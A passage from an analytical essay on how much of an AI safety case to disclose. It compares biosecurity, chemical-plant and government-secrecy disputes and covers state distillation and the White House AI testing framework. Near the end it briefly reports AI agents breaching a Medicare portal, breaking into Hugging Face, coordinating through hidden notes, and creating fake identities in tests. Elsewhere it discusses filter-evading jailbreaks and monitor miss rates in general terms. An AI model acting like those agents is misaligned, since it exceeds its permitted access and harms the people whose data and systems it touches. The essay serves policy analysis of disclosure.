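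EPA admits that the reading rooms work badly. Even large states have few of them, and they are usually far from the plants. (The 2026 proposal also gives the limit as ten plants a year, although the regulation allows ten a month.) Residents can turn to local emergency planning committees instead, but a 2023 survey counted 2,554 active committees and 1,236, about a third of the total, that were inactive or of unknown status. Restricted access does little good if the people who are supposed to provide it no longer do so. AI companies that refer critics to a small group of reviewers could have the same problem.

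Disclosures can also omit or understate hazards, as a 2024 fire at the BioLab plant near Atlanta showed. The fire sent hazardous smoke over Rockdale County. Two sheriff's deputies who responded did not know what was in the smoke, and their lawyer says they have lost 40% to 50% of their lung function. The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026) presents the fire as a warning about the new proposal. But federal investigators found that the rules on risk management plans did not cover BioLab's reactive chemicals, so wider access to the plans would not have told the deputies what was burning. The plant also held nearly twice as much reactive material as it had reported to the county. Readers of a safety case likewise depend on its scope and on whether the company describes its operations correctly, as Anthropic's unfiltered contractor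 chats showed.

The same article reports that at least 880,000 people live or work in the potential danger zones of the 20 largest chemical storage sites in metro Atlanta. One visitor could read 20 scenarios in a reading room in two months, so the restrictions slow local scrutiny without preventing it, which is roughly what Congress intended.

### Narrow secrets and wide ones

No one in the five disputes managed to hide that a danger existed, and mostly they didn't try. Wein described the threat to milk in a newspaper about a month before the journal published the paper, and the NSABB wanted the public to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The arguments were about details, and their outcomes depended on who could still use those details when the public could not.

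| Dispute | Time out of public view | Who could use the details meanwhile | What improved meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk supply | About a month | Government, and journalists with advance copies | Nothing known |
| H5N1 | About six months | The advisory board and the WHO panel | The authors clarified their papers |
| "Type H" toxin | Until other scientists had studied the gene | Few people outside the original team | Little, until others ran tests |
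| DNA screening | Up to two years, and longer for some data | The companies with the flaw, then approved applicants | Most of the flaw was repaired |
| Chemical plants | More than 26 years so far | Officials, and anyone who visits a reading room | Unknown |

Withholding worked best for DNA screening, where the people who could fix the flaw had the details and used the time to fix it. It worked worst for the toxin, where secrecy also slowed down the people who could have corrected the error. Chemical plants fall in between, because officials and determined residents can see the scenarios, but no deadline requires anyone to act on them.

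The invented company should therefore be able to say who will use a withheld detail and how. For disguise F, it could name its own engineers and four other developers, who are all changing their filters. If it can't name anyone, it is in the same position as the toxin researchers, and a mistake in its reasoning could go uncorrected for years.

### Attacks that did not happen

Nobody can count the attacks that secrecy prevented, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. Officials therefore get no credit for blocking a dangerous paper and no blame for blocking a harmless one. The harm from publication is slightly easier to detect, because investigators might trace an attack to the published method it copied, but such attacks are so rare that their absence is only weak evidence that publishing is safe.

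The milk paper shows how little the absence of attacks tells us. Suppose the chance of an attack on the milk supply was 0.1% a year without the paper, and publishing it doubled the chance to 0.2%. The probability of seeing no attack in the 21 years since would be 98% without the paper and 96% with it. Since the absence of an attack is almost equally likely either way, it can't show that the health department was wrong. The same applies to the H5N1 research, whose publication has not led to any known misuse.

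If attacks were expected more often, a quiet period would be stronger evidence that secrecy works, but still limited evidence. Suppose that terrorists would attack a chemical plant once every 20 years on average if the scenarios were online, and once every 40 years under the present rules. The chance of no attack in 26 years would be about 27% at the first rate and 52% at the second. If secrecy had no effect, the first rate would apply under the present rules too. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that secrecy halved the risk or did nothing would, after 26 years without an attack, put the odds at about two to one that it halved the risk. That is some evidence for secrecy, but hardly enough to settle a dispute in which both sides began with strong opinions.

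No one can observe an individual prevented accident either, but accidents are common enough to count. If plants had 150 a year and disclosure prevented a fifth of them, comparing the five years before disclosure with the five years after would almost certainly show the difference. EPA could in principle measure the benefits of openness far better than the Justice Department could ever measure the harms. Officials who considered only what they could measure would therefore tend to publish too much, but they would publish almost nothing if they based policy on the worst imaginable attack.

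An AI company can observe more than a biologist or a chemical plant can. In the weeks after it publishes a safety case, it can check whether blocked requests change and whether more of them use the kind of conversation it identified as poorly defended. A rise could have other causes, such as a jailbreak circulating on a forum, and successful attackers might escape notice. Still, thousands of failed attempts would be far more informative than 26 years without a chemical attack, and a company could share the totals without describing any method.

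### Recipes and arguments

The H5N1 papers and the toxin's sequence were dangerous because they could help someone make a weapon. Changing a filter would not have made them harmless, and the human body can't be updated as a filter can. Most of a safety case does not pose this lasting danger. The assumption of independence does not help anyone make a weapon, and a description of last year's filter loses its value to attackers when the company replaces it. Only the most dangerous answers to the 30 successful requests closely resemble a recipe. The requests themselves are more like the altered DNA sequences, since they defeat a particular safeguard that its owner can improve.

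This difference mostly favors publication, but part of it favors withholding. Misusing the H5N1 papers required a laboratory, materials and years of training. Those barriers may explain why nothing happened after the journals published the papers. If so, the episode is weak evidence about details that take no skill to use, such as a disguised request that anyone with a keyboard can copy. Readers who rely on the biology disputes may therefore underestimate how quickly criminals could use a leaked jailbreak, even though the damage from one jailbreak is usually easier to stop.

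The safety case's ranked list of attacks that worry the company's biologists resembles the national ranking of chemical plants that officials may not publish. Both are dangerous because they sort facts that may already be public. The capability results resemble the discovery that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which even the members who wanted redaction thought the public should know. The list of known weaknesses is most like the milk paper, but the Academy published that paper, so its history cannot show what withholding such a list would have achieved.

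## What rival states would gain from published safety cases

Unlike the terrorists who worried American officials in the milk and chemical plant disputes, a rival state employs its own scientists and spies, and may have an AI industry that competes with the company that wrote the safety case. It could learn from a published case how to train more capable models, how to defeat the company's safeguards, or how to make its own models safer. No government wants to help a rival with the first two. But a government may benefit if a rival's models become safer, because a pandemic that began with advice from a foreign chatbot would cross borders.

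### Clues to how to train a capable model

METR agreed in 2025 that disclosing the training details Anthropic had redacted from its sabotage report "would plausibly benefit its competitors". It thought the gain for transparency or safety would be marginal or even negative. METR did not estimate the size of the benefit to competitors. Anthropic's competitors include American companies as well as Chinese ones.

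The gain from a published safety case would probably be largest for a developer that is short of computing power. Suppose ten training methods look promising but only one works well. A developer that tries them in random order needs 5.5 large experiments on average to find it, and a sentence in a safety case that identifies the method could cut that to one. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, so a Chinese developer gains more from each experiment it can skip than a developer with ample chips does.

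The invented safety case would reveal little of this kind, because readers can judge whether its safeguards stop novices without knowing how the company made its model so capable. A case about sabotage by the model itself needs more of the information a competitor would like to have, such as the estimate of computing power that METR used for Claude Opus 4.

### What rivals can learn from a model's answers

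Rivals can also learn from the model itself through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a strong model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

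Some campaigns are far larger. Lawfare reported that Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of systematically distilling American models. Some of the prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind its previous answer, which can expose reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but did not say that it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

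How much a published training detail would help Chinese developers depends partly on how much of their progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, redacting a paragraph about training protects rather little, because rivals already get most of what they need from other models' answers. But a few details could matter if the other two are right, because Chinese progress would then also depend on the kind of knowledge that Anthropic redacted.

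Even if the official is right, there is some reason to withhold training methods. A student model learns to imitate its teacher's answers, which doesn't show its developer how to build a better teacher. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A description of the teacher's training could help developers with these problems.

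Distillation is a much stronger argument against hiding what a public model can do. A rival with an account can measure most of the model's capabilities itself, although it cannot easily test the version without safeguards.

### Defeating the safeguards with a state's resources

A state needs a guide to the invented company's defenses less than a criminal does. Needing 647 accounts to avoid a review would stop most criminals, but the distillation campaigns against Claude used about 37 times as many. Accounts tied to a verified person are harder to get than ordinary fraudulent ones, but a government can issue its own identity documents. The account checks would probably not stop a determined state, so publishing a description of them would help it little.

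The state's weapons scientists, if it has any, also know far more than the novices in the safety case. They might prefer to steal the model's weights, and none of the invented case's six parts describes how the company protects them.

One defense that the US agencies recommended does depend on secrecy. They suggested that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to know. The same could happen to a critic testing the public model to check a safety case. As with decoy files, a company could announce the practice and keep secret which accounts it affects. The agencies had in effect announced it already by publishing their advice.

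The advisory also described how the six companies disguised and routed their requests. This showed the six companies which of their tricks the agencies had noticed, but the agencies presumably decided that warning other AI companies was worth that disclosure.

### Whether spies would get the private version anyway

A rival state may be able to get the private version of a safety case. Bellovin recalled in RISKS Digest (2009) that the NSA used to assume the Kremlin would get the first unit of any new device, and a company could likewise assume that a rival's intelligence service will get its unredacted safety case. If so, redaction mainly keeps information from the public. The British committee that asked for METR's unredacted assessment could end up knowing less about it than a foreign spy agency does.

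Some evidence supports this gloomy view. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios noted. In written testimony for an April 2026 House committee hearing, Yusuf Mahmood described "increasingly aggressive methods" of theft by Chinese AI companies and state-backed operatives. Anthropic does not claim its security would stop state-backed attackers.

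But the NSA's assumption was a rule for designers, not an estimate of how often the Kremlin succeeded. Bellovin's example of secrecy as a useful extra hurdle was Enigma, the German cipher machine. One obstacle for Britain's skilled codebreakers was that they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors. The connection was in plain alphabetical order, which the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had guessed years earlier.

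Stealing a document is also harder than reading a website. The state has to recruit an insider or break into a network, and if the company notices, it may cut off that access and change its filter. The thieves can't be sure that the document is complete, or even genuine. An intelligence service may also show it to very few people to protect its source, whereas every engineer in the country could read a published report. Stolen material doesn't always go through an intelligence service, though, since the Google engineer allegedly dealt with companies directly.

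How well redaction works also depends on how long a detail stays useful. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of stealing a given private report within any year. A detail that is useful for six months would have about a 71% chance of staying secret for that time, while one that is useful for five years would have about a 3% chance. Redaction could therefore protect the settings of the current filter fairly well, even against a capable state. It would give much less protection to the most dangerous answers from the capability tests, which remain useful after the company has replaced the model. The company should keep those answers out of the private report as well.

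The claim that redaction hides details only from the public is therefore roughly right for lasting details but too strong for short-lived ones. It also applies only to states that are good at stealing secrets, because many governments and nearly all criminals would not get the unredacted version.

### Locks for the other side's warheads

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined the sharing of such technology between rivals in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on his study to explain why the United States could share the design. Both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing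 accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

The United States gave up very little. Someone who understood the lock still needed the code to open it, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, and the lock did not make a Soviet bomb more powerful. In return, the United States reduced the risk that a Soviet officer acting alone would kill Americans.

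The general design of the invented company's safeguards passes much the same test. It is easy to explain, and a foreign developer that copied it would make its own model harder for terrorists to use. The details pass less easily. A full account of the filter could help someone get around it, since a filter has no code to keep secret. Some safety methods also improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape how a model behaves. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the models more useful. If the company described its refusal training in detail, a rival might be able to use the description to make its own model more useful as well as to teach it to refuse.

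The rival also has to want the safeguard. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to stop their own officers from firing missiles without permission, but an AI developer may see a filter as something that annoys customers. In China, 17 companies signed the first round of voluntary safety commitments published by a think tank under the industry ministry. That shows at least some interest, though signing is weak evidence of what the companies do.

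A rival may also be unable to copy the safeguards. Anyone can download the Qwen model that the Shanghai researchers used, so account checks and a compulsory filter would not protect it. The developer of such a model might gain most from learning how to keep dangerous biology out of the training data. Anthropic's 2025 redactions included how it filters its training data. Depending on what the filtering removes, describing it might help a rival build a better model, a safer one or both, so a company should not keep everything about training secret from foreigners.

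### Safety research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of safety research in which rivals could cooperate at acceptable risk. They considered whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared tool. They judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not rule out cooperation on any of the four.

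| Area | Main risks they identified | Counterpart in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to confirm claims about a system | Inspectors may learn about hardware or security; a rival may plant a backdoor | A way to prove that the published test results are genuine |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and best practices | Few, if they record what both sides already know, though states may bend standards to suit themselves | The six-part format and the general rule for reviewing accounts |
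| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | A rival may use it to build more capable models or tamper with it | The software that sends the 1,000 requests and counts the successes |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | They may reveal weapons knowledge or ways to improve performance | The test that compares novices using the bare model with novices using a search engine |

The paper is about cooperation, which differs from publishing. A rival that only reads a safety case gets no access to the company's systems, so it cannot plant a backdoor in them. But a government that shares privately can choose its partners and ask for something in return, which a company cannot do with a public document. The paper examines the risks of cooperation in each area but not the specific benefits, so it cannot show that sharing is worthwhile.

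One precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, suggests how to publish results safely. It let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so an observer could photograph an airfield without seeing every detail of the aircraft. The grouped test results in the invented case work similarly, since a foreign reader learns how often disguise F succeeds but not what it is.

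The paper's warning about evaluations is its most useful part for deciding what to withhold. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it could be, and their methods may work just as well for someone who wants a better model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A numerical test of a dangerous ability can also guide a developer trying to create it. Bucknall and colleagues saw less danger in tests of monitoring and control systems, which is a reason to share the method behind the 3% miss rate, though not the 30 requests.

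### Where the national-security argument is strongest

In the invented case, the argument is strongest for the details of the capability test. A state that wanted a model to help its weapons scientists could use the questions, scoring rules and testers' prompts to measure and improve its own model. The company could not undo that help by retraining its filter. The public does not need these details, because the main result, that novices plan far better with the model without its safeguards, is enough to show why the safeguards matter.

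The argument that publication helps rival states is weaker for the disguises and the filter's other weaknesses. The company has good reasons to withhold those until it has repaired them, but they mostly concern criminals, who, unlike a state, don't have large numbers of accounts or a weapons laboratory. The argument has little force for an outline of the threat model, the general design of the safeguards or the reasoning about remaining risk, because a rival would mainly learn from these how to run a safer model. It might even learn from the company's mistake about independence, if someone has published the correction.

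Safety cases about misaligned models or automated research are harder to publish without helping rivals. Their evidence includes training methods, computing power and the speed of a company's progress. A rival state would like to know all of this, and there is much of it that it could not get by distillation. This gives some support to Anthropic's heavy redactions in November 2026, but not to vagueness about the conclusions.

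## Whether outsiders can tell a real hazard from a convenient excuse

Anthropic said it redacted METR's October assessment because the evidence could help other developers, but outsiders can't check this without reading the removed passages. Anyone who withholds information as dangerous also holds the evidence of the danger, and may have other reasons to withhold it. The passage might reveal a weak safeguard, a trade secret or an admission that someone could use in a lawsuit, and the public can't tell from the redaction which reason applies.

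### Why honest people redact too much

Suppose one passage in the invented safety case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that would cost $1 billion, an expected cost of $1 million. Suppose also that publishing it would be worth $3 million to the public, because critics would use it to correct the company's mistake about independence. The public would then be better off if the passage were published. But the company might receive only $100,000 of the benefit, and if it expects to be held responsible for the whole cost of an attack, it will sincerely conclude that publication is too risky.

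If the company expected to bear only 5% of the cost, or $50,000, it would publish. Over-redaction therefore depends on who expects to be blamed. An official may lose their career for releasing a passage that later turns up in an attacker's notes, but hardly anyone notices when a redaction keeps critics from finding a mistake.

### The White House framework

The most prominent dispute of 2026 over such a claim concerns a US government document. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that created a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. The results determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order also told officials to write a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Selected "trusted partners" would also get early access.

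The White House finalized its AI framework by its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on August 4 officials went through the framework with a group of invited companies but did not publish it. A White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

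Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that, according to people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

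On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. It sued on September 1. Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 heavily redacted pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except the names of two officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did so despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

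FOIA lets agencies withhold records only under listed exemptions. The government claimed Exemptions 1 (national security), 3 (information that another law protects), 4 (confidential business information) and 5 (privileged advice and communications). The first three columns of the table come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarizes the government's letter and index. The last two columns suggest what might be at stake.

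| Record | Pages | Exemptions | What an adversary might gain | Who else might benefit from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 | How developers guard unreleased models, and perhaps which abilities worry the government | Officials who want a free hand, and companies that have read it |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 | Probably little | Officials whose legal authority is in doubt |
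| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 | A list of places from which to steal an unreleased model | Partners with early access, and the officials who approved them |

The government's general security reason was that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". For the messages, it added that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

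That claim is strongest for the messages, because a thief who knew which partners had an unreleased model could go after the one with the weakest security. But secrecy would also hide favoritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, worries about favoritism because early access is valuable and the administration has a record of pitting companies against one another. The government could reduce that worry by publishing its criteria for choosing partners but not their names.

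The government does not claim that the draft order is dangerous. Agencies commonly keep legal advice private so that their lawyers will be candid. But the draft is the only record the government cited on the legal authority for the framework, and it dates from nine days before the president signed the final order. So the public still doesn't know what legal basis officials rely on.

### Is the framework itself dangerous?

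Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues against secrecy on three grounds: the order provides for classifying the benchmarking but not the framework, a White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified, and the government has shown the framework to private companies.

The government could answer each of these points. The framework might quote the classified threshold for covered models. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify a document even after someone has requested it. Showing a document to companies in confidence does not make it public. The order also bars officials from classifying anything to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but someone would have to read the framework to know whether they had done so.

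The other two exemptions fit the framework less well. For Exemption 3, the government relied on a 2015 law that protects cyber threat information that companies share with it. Officials wrote the framework, though they may have included information from companies. Exemption 5 often protects advice given to officials before they make a decision, but the framework was already finished. The exemption can also protect communications with the president, which may be a better argument.

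The hardest claim to believe is that the government could not release any part of the seven pages. The public order already describes the 30-day limit, the trusted partners and the subjects the framework should cover, and the framework presumably repeats some of this.

Some critics would accept partial publication. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology (ARI, 2026). Its 28 signatories range from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but want to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argue that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

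A fellow at the AI Now Institute pointed out in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't assess the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks either. A dangerous model might pass a flawed benchmark, and the outside experts most likely to notice the flaw would never see the benchmark.

No official seems to have set out a full defense of the secrecy, but there is a reasonable one. The order does not require publication. The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) emphasized, so nobody has to obey rules they haven't seen. A rival state could use a description of the security around unreleased models to plan a theft, and could learn from the trusted-partner rules whom to approach.

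The part about theft deserves weight, but it would justify removing only the security provisions, not all seven pages. The part about voluntariness is weaker than it looks. On June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company had to suspend two models worldwide. After that, a developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

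The June directive also shows how a security claim can look different once more facts come out. The government cited an undisclosed national security concern. Senators later wrote that people had since described it as a narrow jailbreak finding (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The government lifted the controls after 18 days. A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, and the senators allowed that the concern may have been real. But customers who lost access on June 12 had no way to judge whether the response was proportionate.

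From what is public, I think the government probably has good reasons to withhold the partners' names and perhaps a few paragraphs of the framework, but has not justified withholding the rest. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none appears to have followed by early December.

### A testing rule is not a safety case

The framework is a rule for testing models, not an argument that any of them is safe. As far as the leaks show, it contains nothing like the invented company's 3% miss rate or list of known weaknesses. Most of it would therefore help an attacker less than a detailed safety case would, so the government needs a stronger reason to withhold it than to withhold a safety case.

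The public also has a stronger claim to read a government testing rule than a company's safety case. A company that writes a safety case is describing its own product and has ordinary rights to its trade secrets, while a testing rule affects many companies, including some that officials did not invite to the meeting. Nolan reports that even companies working with open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit a model for review.

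A common reason for keeping a test secret, that a developer who knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it, hardly applies here. The government has shown the framework to leading developers whose models it would test, and may share the classified threshold with developers too. Most of the people who can't read the framework have no model to submit.

The lawsuit is evidence of how people behave when nobody can check their reasons for secrecy, and AI companies are often in that position. It can't show how much of a safety case is safe to publish. Even if a judge released the framework and no harm followed, the invented company would still have good reason to withhold its 30 successful requests.

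### What developers disclosed, and when

OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions, which were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of these affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

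The list is reassuring because it shows what the subjects were and whether they mattered. But Sato posted it in a reply on LessWrong, where most readers of the evaluation would not have seen it.

Outsiders can judge late disclosure of incidents more easily, because they can compare dates. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The risk of helping attackers could justify keeping a flaw in the portal out of the news until someone repaired it, but not keeping the breach from the government, which needed to know to protect the data. Unless OpenAI only discovered the breach in September, the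 delay must have another explanation.

Some delays do happen because a company doesn't yet know what happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Nolan, OpenAI researchers told a security conference in August that they had traced the incident to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A company can't report what it hasn't yet worked out, so a three-month gap is not in itself evidence of concealment.

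AISI was quicker, reporting in early August that two models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests in July. It admitted that it had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It described the behavior, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub, in terms too general to be much use to a criminal.

A company could make its delays easier to judge by giving three dates for each incident: when it happened, when the company discovered it, and when it told the people affected. These dates would rarely help an attacker, so a company that withheld them on security grounds would need a strong justification.

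### Five checks on claims of danger

Each check in the table would catch a different kind of abuse.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marked redactions, with a reason for each | Silent cuts, and reasons that contradict known facts | A false reason that fits the known facts, and anything nobody wrote down |
| Reviewers who can dispute the redactions | Reasons that look false to anyone who reads the passage | Mistakes that reviewers share with the company |
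| Expiry dates | Secrets that people keep out of habit or long after a repair | Silence that only has to last until a sale or a vote |
| Full text kept for regulators | Later rewriting, and false statements that an investigation exposes | Anything that nobody has a reason to look up |
| Judges who read the document in private | Legal grounds that do not fit the document | Poor judgments about technical dangers |

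The government's two responses to Protect Democracy show how much outsiders' ability to judge its claims depends on how well it marks what it withholds. Readers could learn little from the 132 pages from September except how much was missing. The October index contained none of the withheld text, but readers could learn from it that the government was already clearing trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before it finished the framework. They could also see that the government had listed no terms for GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for software flaws, although Protect Democracy had asked for them, and they could compare the claim of grave damage with the official's remark in August.

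An index only states the reasons for redactions, but a reviewer who reads the hidden text can check them. Suppose the invented company marks 20 redactions "public safety", but only five of them hide anything dangerous. A reviewer who reads four at random would almost certainly find a false label, because the chance of drawing four honest ones is about 0.1%. But if the only false label hides the fact that the 30 successful requests share a disguise, reading four gives the reviewer just a 20% chance of finding it. Reviewers therefore need to read every redaction, as METR did when it found a wrong label among the five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

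The White House framework has no such reviewer. The companies that have read it are poor substitutes, because they may benefit if their competitors don't know what it says. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

If secrecy has an expiry date, the text is published on that date unless its owner gives a new reason to withhold it. A date a year away would be little help with the White House framework, because Protect Democracy wanted the text while lawmakers were still voting and models were still under review. The government took 84 days to refuse the request, long enough for two full 30-day reviews and most of a third. A dishonest company could also avoid the expiry date by grouping an embarrassing passage with the dangerous answers that should stay secret permanently.

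California's requirement that developers keep unredacted documents for five years works mainly as a deterrent. A manager who knows that an investigator may compare the redacted and unredacted versions has a reason not to lie. But the comparison may come only after an accident. In the White House dispute, the government holds the secret, so Congress would have to do the checking. The senators who wrote about the June directive asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The framework could take the same form, with public general rules and any classified thresholds in an annex for Congress.

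FOIA also allows a judge to read withheld records in private and order the release of any part that no exemption covers. A judge could read the seven-page framework in less than an hour. But judges usually defer to officials on national security, sometimes without reading the records. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on the crash of a bomber that had been testing secret equipment, even though no judge had read it. After the government declassified the report decades later, relatives of the dead found evidence of poor maintenance and, in their view, no military secrets. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005 because it thought the Air Force could reasonably have worried about revealing how the bomber worked.

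This check would seldom apply to a company's safety case, because FOIA does not cover private companies. A judge might read the unredacted version if someone sued the company, or if the company had given a copy to a federal agency and someone requested it from the agency. The agency could respond to the request by claiming Exemption 4, as the government did for the names of the trusted partners.
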